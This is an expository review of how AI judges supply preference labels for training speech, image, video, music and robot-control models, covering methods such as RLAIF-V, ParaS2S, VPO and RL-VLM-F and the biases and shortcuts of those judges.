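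This is good evidence that the labels improved what people care about, at least in the words spoken. Listeners had instructions to ignore audio quality, clarity and intonation, so they were judging nearly the same thing as Mistral. GPT-4o's ratings of the transcripts correlated moderately with the listeners' ratings (0.51).

The judge read only transcripts, so its labels could not directly reward better sound. At 1.3B, estimated sound quality went from 3.99 to 3.98, as expected. At 7B it rose from 3.80 to 4.08 after one round, and the model with the best StoryCloze results scored 3.99. Lin and colleagues point out that Whisper needs clear speech to transcribe correctly, so the labels may reward clarity indirectly. The evidence for this is thin, since next-token training alone raised the 1.3B model's estimate by 0.09. The more important finding is that quality did not collapse, since Lin and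 colleagues had worried that the policy might learn to produce noise that Whisper happened to transcribe as good prose.

### What a transcript loses and adds

TWIST was an easy case for a text-only judge because its speech tokens mainly record which sounds were spoken, so the policy had little control over tone. A voice assistant has much more to get right. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists what transcription wholly or partly removes, including intonation, emotion, the speaker's state, overlapping voices, timing and background sounds. Transcription also removes emphasis and the speaker's identity. If an assistant answers bad news in a cheerful voice, the transcript may show only a kind sentence.

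Transcription also adds errors. If the recognizer gets a word wrong, a sensible reply can look like nonsense and become the rejected example. Lin and colleagues cut their prompts at word boundaries partly to avoid this. The recognizer can also turn slurred speech into a clean sentence, so the label rewards speech that a listener would struggle to follow.

One remedy is to keep the text judge and describe the sound to it. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) does this for spoken replies that should depend on how the user speaks. A user who says "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" happily should get a different answer from one who says it angrily. Separate models transcribe the speech, classify the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and describe the tone of the reply. GPT-4.1 reads all this and rates the exchange from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues trained the emotion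 and sarcasm classifiers on the same sentences spoken in different styles, to keep them from guessing the mood from the words.

Three experts scored the same exchanges. The text judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.62 for an OpenAI audio model that was given the recordings. The audio model often inferred a plausible mood from the words and ignored the voice. When Yang and colleagues gave the text judge the user's true emotion and other traits instead of the classifiers' guesses, the correlation rose to 0.78. Removing the description of the reply's tone lowered it only to 0.76. In this test, knowing how the user sounded mattered more than knowing how the assistant sounded, presumably because a reply's wording usually shows when it has misread the user's mood.

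The pipeline was too slow to run during training, so Yang and colleagues trained a single audio model to reproduce 320,000 of its scores and used that as the reward model for GRPO. They started with a speech model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO raised its average judge score from 3.96 to 4.38. Ten listeners who had not seen the scoring guidelines rated a sample of the replies, and their average rating rose from 4.00 to 4.30, a somewhat smaller gain than in the judge's scores.

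A description still loses detail. *AURAL* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone saying "I am fine" in an upset voice. The word "upset" is accurate but doesn't convey how much hesitation, tension and sadness the voice contains.

### Separate labels for words and sound

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds on Lin and colleagues' method by using four separate sets of preference pairs, one for each quality being judged. For meaning, a text model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated candidate replies. For sound quality, an automatic predictor called UTMOS chose the best and worst of several recordings of the same reply. Because the words in each pair were identical, that label could reflect only the sound. For the third set, a speech recognizer measured intelligibility, and for the fourth, an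 emotion model compared each recording with a human speaker's.

When Arora and colleagues trained on each collection alone, it improved the quality it targeted. Estimated sound quality rose from 2.16 to 3.06, and the recognizer's error rate fell from 6.1% to 3.3%. Training on all four together kept most of these gains but made the emotional match worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the text judge favours safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. If so, labels for the words can make the speech sound worse even when other labels are meant to prevent this. One weakness of the study is that it used UTMOS both to choose the training pairs and to measure the improvement, and no human listeners checked the result.

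Wang and colleagues instead choose the judge according to the question. Their policy is a speech model that reasons in vectors before it answers, and during reinforcement learning it answers each question eight times. A program checks answers that are plainly right or wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which works from text, judges open-ended answers. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which accepts audio, judges answers to questions that depend on the recording, such as what emotion a speaker is expressing. This avoids paying for a judge that accepts audio on a spoken mathematics problem, where the voice makes no difference.

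For some tasks, only the sound matters. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a system that removes noise from speech using video of the speaker. An audio model called SALMONN takes the enhanced speech as input and writes a short assessment, for example that the speech is clear but has some background noise. A text sentiment classifier then converts the assessment to a score from 1 to 5. The reward is how much this score improves on the score for the original system's output.

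The blind comparison was small, with 21 listeners and ten recordings per pairing, but the preferences were large. Listeners chose the new system over the original 96.7% of the time, and over a system that Chen and colleagues trained in the same way, but with a standard numerical predictor of quality as the reward, 67.6% of the time. A developer can read the verbal assessments to see why a recording scored well. But SALMONN tends to reuse stock phrases such as "distorted and muffled", and two recordings that get the same phrase also get the same score.

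### How well judges that hear agree with listeners

A judge given the recording may not use it, even though its overall agreement with people can look respectable. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for generated conversations, compared an automated judge with people on six aspects of speech. Agreement was 65% to 73% with individual listeners and 66% to 82% with the majority view. The scoring gives half credit when one side picks a winner and the other calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

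Tests that hold the words fixed are more revealing. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used a speech synthesizer to voice each sentence in two contrasting emotions and a language model to write a suitable reply to each version. The judge heard one recording and chose between the two replies. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the best of 11 models, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 55%. A hint to attend to emotion raised this to 65%. Five people took the same kind of test and scored from 62% to 100%.

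Yet Gemini 3 Pro could distinguish the two recordings. When Miller and colleagues gave it both recordings and both replies and asked it to match them, it was right 84% of the time, or 91% with the hint. Having both recordings to compare apparently made it use more than the words, which were identical. But a judge that labels training data normally receives only one version of what the user said.

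Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, found a related weakness in judges that receive written information as well as sound. When a recording came with a wrong emotion label, five of the six judges identified the emotion correctly 10% of the time or less, which is below chance for eight emotions. A wrong label for the language being spoken did much less harm, and four of the six still named the language correctly at least 97% of the time. The judges seem to rely on the audio when they can recognize a quality well from it, and otherwise on the text. Adding a written description to the audio is therefore risky for the qualities that audio models recognize poorly.

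Judges can also detect a feature but give it the wrong weight. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one feature of a recording at a time and had five judges compare the two versions in both orders. Fifteen listeners also judged a sample of these comparisons. The table shows how often each group preferred the first version, with a tie counting as half.

| Comparison | Judges | Listeners |
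|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels, against the same recording | 58% | 61% |
| Richer wording, against concise wording with the same meaning | 71% | 55% |
| Happy delivery, against neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad delivery, against neutral | 40% | 22% |

Length alone does not explain why the judges preferred the richer wording. When Huo and colleagues lengthened the concise recording with silence or by repeating it, the judges did not choose it more often. Their labels for speech quality therefore partly reflected the script, and a policy trained on those labels could learn to be wordy and upbeat.

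The loudness result shows that a judge can agree with people and still reward something other than better speech. People and judges both favour the louder recording, so a policy could earn the reward just by turning up the volume. Setting every recording to the same loudness before judging removes the problem. Other shortcuts are harder to find, because the judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed their verdict.

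Speech judges also detect some kinds of fault better than others. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked trained linguists to mark 860 synthetic utterances on ten aspects of speech, then tested four audio models as judges and four automatic predictors of listeners' ratings. The audio models were better at catching errors in individual words, while the predictors were more sensitive to rhythm, intonation and voice. Neither group reliably caught the full range of faults. *GSRM* (2026), which trains a reward model for natural-sounding speech, attributes the main difficulty to extracting fine acoustic cues from the recording rather than reasoning about them. Training a judge to extract these cues may therefore help more than only enlarging its language model.

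### Sound effects and music

Developers have begun to use similar feedback for sound other than speech. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following via Fine-Grained Feedback from Audio-Aware Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models that accept audio input to label clips from TangoFlux, which generates sounds from written descriptions, and then trains TangoFlux on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The judge can check something definite, such as whether a clip contains the sounds named in the description.

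Music is harder because listeners' tastes differ. *TuneJury* (2026) is a reward model trained on human choices between pieces of generated music. On one benchmark, it predicted listeners' votes about as well as two of its developers did, although those two judged only 30 pairs. Its developers then used it to steer music generators without collecting more human labels. The generators' scores rose, but the scores came from the reward model itself, so they don't establish that listeners would like the music more.

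The music reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) scores pieces on musicality and on how well they follow the request, but the two scores correlate more than they should if they measured separate qualities. The model also tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher musicality scores than electronic or experimental music. A generator trained on those scores could improve its average by making an experimental piece sound more like pop, even when the user had asked for something strange.

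## The case from images, video and robots: labels from models that can see

Audio judges often based their verdicts on the words of a reply even when they had the recording. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could ignore a picture in the same way. Developers have still used such models as judges to train systems that describe images, generate images or control simulated robots. In the best-documented cases, people or an independent test confirmed that the trained system had improved. Most of these projects ask the judge a narrow question that can be answered by looking at the image, rather than asking which output is better overall.

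### Checking a description claim by claim

Models that describe pictures often mention things that are not there. To reduce these hallucinations, Yu and colleagues developed RLAIF-V, in which a judge model checks each claim in a description with a yes-or-no question instead of rating the whole description. A language model first extracts the claims, leaving out opinions. The judge rejects a claim if it assigns a higher probability to "no" than to "yes". A description's score starts at zero and drops by one for each rejected claim.

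Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat walking one dog past a closed bakery. Caption A reads "A woman in a red coat walks her dog past a bakery, which is closed." Caption B reads "A woman in a red coat walks two dogs past a bakery while a man waves from the window." The judge's answers might look like this:

| Question | Caption | "Yes" | "No" | Claim rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the woman wearing a red coat? | Both | 0.95 | 0.03 | No |
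| Is she walking past a bakery? | Both | 0.88 | 0.09 | No |
| Is she walking one dog? | A | 0.90 | 0.07 | No |
| Is the bakery closed? | A | 0.42 | 0.51 | Yes, wrongly |
| Is she walking two dogs? | B | 0.15 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Is a man waving from the window? | B | 0.20 | 0.74 | Yes |

Caption A scores −1 and caption B scores −2, so A becomes the preferred example even though the judge got one question wrong. If the judge had also accepted the claim about the imaginary man, the scores would have tied and the pair would have produced no label.

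To compare whole captions, the judge would have to find every claim, check each one against the picture and weigh the errors, without letting the phrasing affect the result. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking the same kind of judge for one overall quality score per answer, using a long prompt with several criteria. People agreed with 66.7% of the resulting labels, compared with 96.7% of those from claim checking. Both figures are inflated, because a pair that people considered equal counted as agreement.

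The difference also showed up in training. The policy, LLaVA 1.5 7B, originally mentioned at least one nonexistent object in 54.5% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, a test of detailed image descriptions. Training on the overall scores lowered the rate only to 53.1%, while training on the claim-based labels lowered it to 20.6%. So the judge had useful information about the pictures that asking for an overall score did not elicit.

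The trained model's quality also depends on which descriptions are compared. Yu and colleagues sample all of them from the current policy, with the same request and settings, so that the descriptions in each pair are similar in style and differ mainly in content. When they replaced the preferred descriptions with human-written ones, the labels became more accurate but the trained model got worse, with a hallucination rate of 25.7% instead of 10.1%. They suspect that the policy learned superficial features of the human texts. They also discard pairs in which the preferred description is too short, since a description can avoid errors simply by saying less. After this step, preferred and rejected descriptions differ in length by less than one word on average.

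### What claim checking achieved

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO, sampling new answers to 4,000 requests from the latest policy in each round. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on labels from a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and OmniLMM 12B on its own labels. People also looked for hallucinations in the answers to 146 requests, and an automated comparison measured how often each model's answer was better overall than GPT-4V's.

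| Model | Descriptions with a nonexistent object | Answers in which people found a hallucination | Overall wins against GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, before | 54.5% | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, after | 10.5% | 44.5% | 22.5% |
| Its judge, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B, before | 19.4% | 52.7% | 18.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B, after judging itself | 4.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% |
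| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | – |

After training, the smaller policy hallucinated less than its judge, and OmniLMM improved without a stronger model to learn from. Both results make sense if checking one claim is easier than writing a long description without a mistake. A model can invent a second dog while describing an image and still answer correctly when asked whether there is one.

In the same comparison with GPT-4V, the trained OmniLMM won 58.1% of the time on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall (last column). The labels are based on counting false claims, so they don't reward an answer for being complete, well organized or useful. The training did not noticeably damage other abilities, though, and OmniLMM's score on MMStar, a general test of visual understanding, rose from 39.7 to 40.9.

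Yu and colleagues also used a model's own feedback to choose among its answers. DPO leaves the policy with an implied score for any answer, so they had the model write several answers and return the one with the highest score. Summing the score over all tokens favoured short answers, so they used the average per token. In one test with 64 candidates, answers picked by the summed score were 7.7 words shorter than average, while those picked by the per-token score were 3.9 words longer. Picking the best of 16 answers lowered OmniLMM's hallucination rate, as checked by people, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

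Claim checking is slow because a long description can require a dozen or more questions. For the 7B model, sampling and labelling the answers took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 6 hours for training. But the labels can be reused to train other models. Training on pairs from the first round of OmniLMM's training reduced hallucinations in four other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM.

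### From pictures to video

The method has since been used to train a released model. In *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and video. One stage of its training uses RLAIF-V, with pairs from both images and video. Earlier in training, the developers also used claim checks to filter the long-reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning.

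On Object HalBench, 9.3% of MiniCPM-V 4.5's descriptions mentioned a nonexistent object, compared with 12.3% for GLM-4.1V, a model of similar size, and 17.0% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. GLM-4.1V is the fairer comparison because it and MiniCPM-V both reasoned before answering, while the Qwen model did not. MiniCPM-V's developers credit the RLAIF-V stage for the low rate, which is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. The descriptions are of still images, so the results provide little evidence about the video labels. A claim about video can be harder to check, since the judge may need several frames to tell whether a man put down his cup before or after he answered the phone.

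A text-only judge can label video descriptions too, if an accurate account of the video already exists. *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reference caption for each training video and uses a language model to split it into single events. A second language model compares each new caption with this list and counts the missing, incorrect and invented events. If the list has ten events and a caption omits two, misdescribes one and invents one, its error rate is 40%. The method labels the caption with the lower rate in each pair as preferred and discards pairs with nearly equal rates. Several rounds of DPO reduced captioning errors by 28%.

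Unlike RLAIF-V, this method penalizes omissions, so a policy can't improve its score just by saying less. But it requires a thorough reference caption for every video. If the reference leaves out a dog barking in the background, the method counts an extra error against a new caption that correctly mentions the bark.

### Rewarding a drawing through its description

An image generator works from a fixed text prompt, and the picture it produces may not match. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) checked the picture by turning it back into text. They gave each generated image to LLaVA with the question "what is happening in this image?" and compared the answer with the original prompt using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. They used the version of BERTScore that measures how well the description matches each part of the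 prompt, so the reward is high when the description covers everything the user asked for, and extra details barely lower it.

Black and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as their policy. This diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. They treated each step as a decision, and training made all the steps that led to a picture more or less likely depending on the reward for the finished picture.

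The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Training made the generated images match their prompts much better. At first, the model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because there were no successes to reinforce, but the model improved on it by learning from prompts with other animals. The model also improved on animals and activities that were not in the training prompts, such as a duck taking an exam.

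Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although neither the prompts nor the reward specified that style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Most existing pictures of animals doing household chores may be cartoons, so the model drew on those. Or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, in which case the policy was adapting to a weakness of the judge. Either way, the reward did little to prevent the drift, because a short answer about what is happening in a picture names the animal and the activity but may not mention the style, and details it omits cannot affect the score.

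Black and colleagues asked the same question about every image, but they noted that a language model could write questions to suit each prompt. Developers of image generators now do something similar.

### Separate questions for separate faults

*WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes a model that generates and edits images. Four separately trained judge models score the images it generates. One checks whether an image matches the prompt, and the others assess its visual appeal, its lettering and how natural it looks.

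The first judge works from a list of criteria written for each prompt before training starts. For a poster with three red balloons to the left of the word "SALE", the criteria might be that there are balloons, that there are three, that they are red, that they are to the left of the word, and that the word is correct. The criteria come from a curated pool that covers features such as counts, positions, actions and objects that should be absent. Criteria that matter most for the prompt get more weight. The list is written without access to any images, so the policy's output cannot influence it, and the judge applies the same criteria to every candidate for a prompt.

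During training, this judge receives all the candidates for a prompt together and gives a verdict, with evidence, on every criterion for every image. According to the WeChat team, this makes small differences easier to detect and keeps the standard from shifting between calls. Consistency within a group is particularly useful because the training depends on how the candidates compare. However, judging images side by side could bring back position bias, which scoring them one at a time largely avoids. The team also puts the four judges' scores on a common scale within each group before combining them, so that a judge with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the others.

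Some of the questions were too hard for general-purpose vision-language models, which often missed malformed structures and defects in Chinese characters, such as a missing stroke. The team therefore trained specialized detectors. To build training data for the malformed-structure detector, it gave a general model the broad kind of deformity in each image. With that hint, the model could usually locate and explain the fault, and the team trained the detector on these explanations.

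Visual appeal is harder to reduce to a checklist, so one model compares pairs of images made from the same prompt, considering composition, lighting and colour among other things. The results of comparing an image with several others are combined into a score, and a second model learns to predict that score from the image alone. The second model then scores images while the image generator is being trained, which takes much less compute than running all the comparisons.

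Editing needs a different reward, because the easiest way to preserve a photograph is to leave it alone. *WeLM-Image* uses a checklist for each instruction to produce three scores between 0 and 1: P for carrying out the instruction, C for preserving everything else, and Q for visual quality. It combines them like this:

reward = P × (0.4 + 0.4 × C + 0.2 × Q)

A user might ask the model to remove a car from a street scene. If the model returns the photograph unchanged, C and Q are both 1 but P is 0, so the reward is 0. A weighted average of the three scores, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, would have given the unchanged photograph 0.6. If the model removes the car but damages the building behind it, P and Q might be 1 and C 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.8.

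The finished model came first among the open models tested on PRISM-Bench, a benchmark also scored by vision-language models. That result reflects the whole system, including a pool of about 600 million images, so it gives little idea of how much the judges contributed.

### One judge and a filter

NVIDIA used a simpler arrangement for the image generator in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026). In a single call, one judge scores an image's technical quality and six aspects of its match with the prompt, including counting, actions and lettering. The reward is 0.7 times the overall match plus 0.3 times the quality. An image with a match of 0.9 and a quality of 0.5 gets 0.78. A more polished image with the wrong number of objects might have a match of 0.6 and a quality of 0.9, which gives 0.69.

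This generator produces an image as a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model produces words, so NVIDIA could use GRPO almost unchanged. The policy generates 32 images for each prompt, because smaller groups gave noisy averages in pilot runs. The system trains on a group only if its highest and lowest scores for matching the prompt differ by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale. Otherwise it discards the group and tries another prompt.

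The filter keeps GRPO from turning tiny differences in score into large advantages by removing groups in which all the images are about equal in quality. It can still miss such a group, because a single erratic score among 32 can create a gap of 2 points.

As the policy improved, its reward levelled off and fewer groups passed the filter. NVIDIA then introduced longer, harder prompts, which restored useful differences between the images. In side-by-side examples selected by NVIDIA, reinforcement learning improved lettering, object structure and counting. On GenEval, a test of objects, colours, counts and positions, the trained generator scored 81.0, below every open-weight model for which NVIDIA lists a score. This suggests that good labels can improve a generator without making up for differences in its design and earlier training.

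After training, NVIDIA also uses a vision-language model to choose the best of up to four images for a user's request. Together with a language model that plans the image first, this selection raises the GenEval score to 86.4 without further changes to the generator.

### Which camera image is closer to the goal

Robots are usually trained with a reward function, a formula that measures their progress. These formulas take effort to write, particularly for tasks that involve something like cloth, whose shape is hard to capture in a few numbers. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the formula with a one-sentence goal and a vision-language model that compares pictures of the scene.

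The policy and the reward model both start with random parameters. As the policy acts, the system saves images of the results. At intervals, it draws random pairs of these images and prompts the judge to describe each image and compare how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt includes this analysis and asks the judge to choose the first image, the second, or no discernible difference. The system discards the undecided pairs and trains the reward model on the rest, using the Bradley–Terry model. The updated reward model then rescores all the policy's past experience, and the policy learns from the new scores.

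Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling any. The method beat every alternative that used only images and a description of the goal. One alternative had the vision-language model rate each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because most of the ratings were 0 and the reward model learned to predict only 0. When most attempts fail, comparing two images is more useful than rating each one, because the comparison can still show which is closer to the goal.

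The system also matched or beat labels from the benchmarks' own reward functions on six of the seven tasks, with folding a cloth as the exception. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the benchmark's reward function gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it.

The judge gave more correct labels than incorrect ones on every task, measured against those same reward functions. It was generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress, so many of its errors were on images that were almost equally good, where a wrong label does less harm. Having the judge analyse the images before choosing also helped on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it.

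The simulator made judging easier because Wang and colleagues could make the robot arm invisible, which they did in three tasks to focus the judge on the object. With a real camera, they would have to edit the arm out of each picture.

A single image also cannot show movement. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* that a picture of an arm near an object doesn't show whether the arm is approaching or moving away. They instead give GPT-4o-mini a text record of the positions of the gripper, the object and the target over ten time steps. The model compares each pair of movements twice, in opposite orders, and they keep the label only if it picks the same movement both times.

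This check removed 34% to 38% of the pairs on the four tasks where Tu and colleagues measured it. Lee and colleagues, working with text, had averaged the labels from the two orders, which gives a contradictory pair a label near 0.5. Tu and colleagues also tried labeling such pairs 0.5, but discarding them trained the reward model more efficiently.

The check alone wasn't enough to teach the robot to press a button. It raised the judge's agreement with the benchmark's reward function from 58.2% of pairs to 64.8%, but the policy failed to learn the task with or without it. Early in training, most pairs consist of two aimless movements, so it is hard to say which is better. Tu and colleagues therefore had the language model write out a better movement as a list of positions, and labelled it as preferred over the robot's own. These movements don't have to be physically possible, because they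 are used only to train the reward model to recognise progress. With this addition, agreement on the robot's own movements reached 72.3%, and the policy pressed the button about as reliably as one trained directly on the benchmark's reward function.

The two methods suit different problems. A list of positions over time captures movement, but it would describe a crumpled cloth poorly, and Tu and colleagues got exact positions from the simulator. A camera image shows the cloth but not which way the arm is moving. Both methods benefit from goals that are easy to state and check, such as an open drawer or a pressed button.

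### When the question cannot be narrowed

A judge can be asked directly about an extra dog, a missing balloon or a half-open drawer because each is visible. But whether an answer about a picture is helpful, or safe to give, depends on what the user needs and can't always be broken down into visible facts. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) return to human labels for this kind of judgement in *Beyond Reward Scoring*.

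One method trains two copies of the same vision-language model, a generator that answers questions about images and a critic that judges the answers. The training data are 39,369 pairs of answers with human preference labels, most of them for helpfulness and the rest for safety. Both models choose the better answer in each pair, and the critic can revise its choice after reading the generator's reasons. If the generator's choice and the critic's final choice both match the human label, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. It earns a reward if the critic prefers the new version to the old one.

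Zou and colleagues tested three model sizes, from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, and at every size the trained models were better than the original at both judging and writing answers. The method still depends on an AI judge to reward the new answers, but only for requests on which that judge has just agreed with a person.

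## The case for training the prompt and leaving the generator alone

Tencent and NVIDIA used their judges' scores to change the image generators. That requires access to a generator's parameters, which people using it through a website or paid service do not have. They can still train a prompt writer, which changes only the wording of the request, using preference labels on the finished pictures or videos. In several studies, people preferred the results to those from users' own prompts. But much of the improvement comes from adding detail to a short request, which a language model can do without preference labels. A prompt writer can also raise its scores by changing what the user asked for.

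### How a preference between pictures reaches the prompt

Suppose a user types "a fox in a library". The prompt writer samples four longer versions, one with the fox asleep on a pile of atlases, another with moonlight through a tall window. A frozen generator draws a picture from each. The judge receives the pictures and the user's original words, and scores the pictures 7.8, 7.1, 6.4 and 5.0. With DPO, the prompt for the highest-scoring picture becomes the preferred example and the prompt for the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. With GRPO, each prompt gets an advantage based on its picture's score.

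The judge has to compare each picture with the original request because the policy controls the rewritten prompt. If the judge used the rewritten prompt instead, the policy could get high scores by writing prompts for pictures that are easy to draw, such as a fox on a plain background.

Ordinary gradient training would need to trace how a tiny change in the prompt alters the score. But a prompt consists of separate words, and a word such as "fox" can't be changed by a tiny amount. A closed generator also returns only the picture, not the calculations that produced it. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only a score that can rank the outputs, as Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDB-Reward*. DPO can use the same rankings in the form of pairs.

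Most image generators start from random noise, so the same prompt can give a good picture once and a poor one the next time. A label based on one picture per prompt may therefore reflect luckier noise rather than better wording. Deganutti and colleagues reduce this problem by giving all the prompts in a group the same starting noise.

Supporters of this approach say it takes little compute. Deganutti and colleagues trained 29.1 million parameters added to a 9-billion-parameter language model, though the generator still had to produce a picture for every candidate prompt. The changes are also readable, so a user who dislikes the moonlight can find it in the new prompt and delete it, whereas a change to a generator's parameters shows up only in its pictures. The same prompt writer can also work with several generators, including ones that the prompt writer's developer cannot retrain.

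### Promptist and BeautifulPrompt

Hao and colleagues built one of the first such systems, Promptist, in 2023. They fine-tuned it on pairs of prompts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on two automatic scores, one for a picture's beauty and one for its match with the request. *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average aesthetic score of 5.87 for images from human-written prompts, 5.47 for images from shortened versions of those prompts, and 6.26 for images from Promptist's expansions of the shortened versions. Promptist therefore beat the human prompts on a kind of score that it had been trained to increase.

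*BeautifulPrompt* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), another early system, uses reward models that read only text. It first generates eight pictures from each rewritten prompt, each starting from different noise. PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between generated images, scores the pictures, and one reward model learns to predict the average score from the original and rewritten prompts. A second reward model predicts an aesthetic score from the rewritten prompt alone. The final reward is 0.7 times the first prediction plus 0.3 times the second.

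Once these reward models exist, reinforcement learning can run without generating any pictures. Cao and colleagues also tried scoring actual pictures during training, but this made training unstable and brought only small gains. They conclude that a reward model has to understand language to guide a prompt writer well. Averaging may also have helped, since a predicted average over eight pictures is steadier than the score of a single one. However, a reward model that reads only the prompt cannot detect when the policy finds a wording that makes the generator fail in some new way.

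Ten people compared pictures for 200 requests and chose BeautifulPrompt's at least 57% of the time against every alternative, including ChatGPT's rewrites and the original prompts. The automatic aesthetic score rose from 5.50 to 6.52. But the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original request fell from 0.27 to 0.24, which Cao and colleagues regard as a small loss. Their examples suggest the loss comes from rewrites such as the one that turned "A majestic sailing ship" into a massive one in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, followed by keywords such as "unreal engine" and "8K".

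### Labels from finished videos

Keywords that improve pictures can make videos worse. *Prompt-A-Video* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Promptist's rewrites on two video generators. The average rating from VideoScore, a model that judges generated videos, fell from 3.12 to 2.96 for Open-Sora 1.2 and from 2.99 to 2.87 for CogVideoX. Ji and colleagues explain that image prompts mostly describe composition and colour, with little about movement, and that video generators respond less to general praise such as "high quality".

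Good video prompts were also scarce, so Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o produce them by trial and error. GPT-4o wrote three new versions of a request, the generator made a video from each, and several models scored the videos. The three best prompts and their scores went back to GPT-4o for the next round. After four rounds, the best prompt became the target for supervised fine-tuning if it passed a minimum score on every measure. This produced about 3,000 pairs of original and improved prompts for each generator.

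Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs slightly lowered the average VideoScore rating for both generators. Ji and colleagues then sampled five rewrites of each request, generated the videos, and used the prompts that produced the best and worst videos as a pair for DPO. After two rounds, the average rating was 3.32 for Open-Sora and 3.06 for CogVideoX, both higher than with the users' own prompts. The improvement came from the preference labels rather than the improved prompts that GPT-4o had supplied as examples.

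VideoScore both helped choose the training pairs and measured these gains, so a separate benchmark, VBench, is a useful check. On a different set of requests, VBench's motion score fell from 0.44 to 0.29 for Open-Sora and from 0.70 to 0.54 for CogVideoX, whereas VideoScore's motion rating had risen for Open-Sora and hardly changed for CogVideoX. Ji and colleagues suspect that training for visual quality and consistency suppressed movement, since a video with little movement is easier to keep consistent. After watching the videos, they consider the loss negligible. Three people compared videos for 100 requests and favoured those made with the trained prompts, but that study is too small to settle whether users would miss the motion.

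### VPO's two kinds of preference pair

*VPO* addresses a weakness of relying on the video alone, which is that a prompt can lead to an attractive video of the wrong thing. Its policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, has to write prompts that are harmless, accurate and helpful. An accurate prompt keeps to the user's request, except where safety requires a change. A helpful prompt gives the generator enough detail to make a good video. This detail matters because video generators are trained on long, careful descriptions, while users tend to type a few words.

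Most of the training requests came from a public collection of more than a million requests that people had sent to video generators. For supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o rewrote about 10,000 requests, checked its rewrites against the three principles, and corrected any faulty ones. The policy learned to reproduce the final rewrites.

The preference stage uses about 10,000 other requests, with four rewrites sampled for each. GPT-4o checks each rewrite without any video. If the user asked for two children flying kites and the rewrite mentions only one, GPT-4o points out the error and writes a corrected prompt. The corrected prompt becomes the preferred example and the faulty rewrite becomes the rejected one, so this label compares a prompt with its correction, not with another sample from the policy.

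CogVideoX makes a video from each rewrite that passes the check. VisionReward, a reward model for images and video, scores the videos, and two rewrites of the same request form a preference pair if their scores differ by more than 0.5. Because the text check comes first, a prompt that fails it cannot be preferred for producing a good-looking video. The two kinds of pair total about 5,000, and a single DPO run uses them all.

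The table shows scores on MonetBench, a video benchmark. Open-Sora's last two rows use a prompt writer trained for CogVideoX-2B.

| Source of the prompt | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | Open-Sora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own query | 3.27 | 3.77 | 2.90 |
| Promptist | 2.87 | 3.42 | – |
| GPT-4o, given a few examples | 3.58 | 4.03 | 3.07 |
| VPO after supervised fine-tuning | 3.59 | 4.01 | 3.08 |
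| VPO with video labels only | 3.72 | 4.12 | – |
| VPO with text and video labels | 3.76 | 4.15 | 3.18 |

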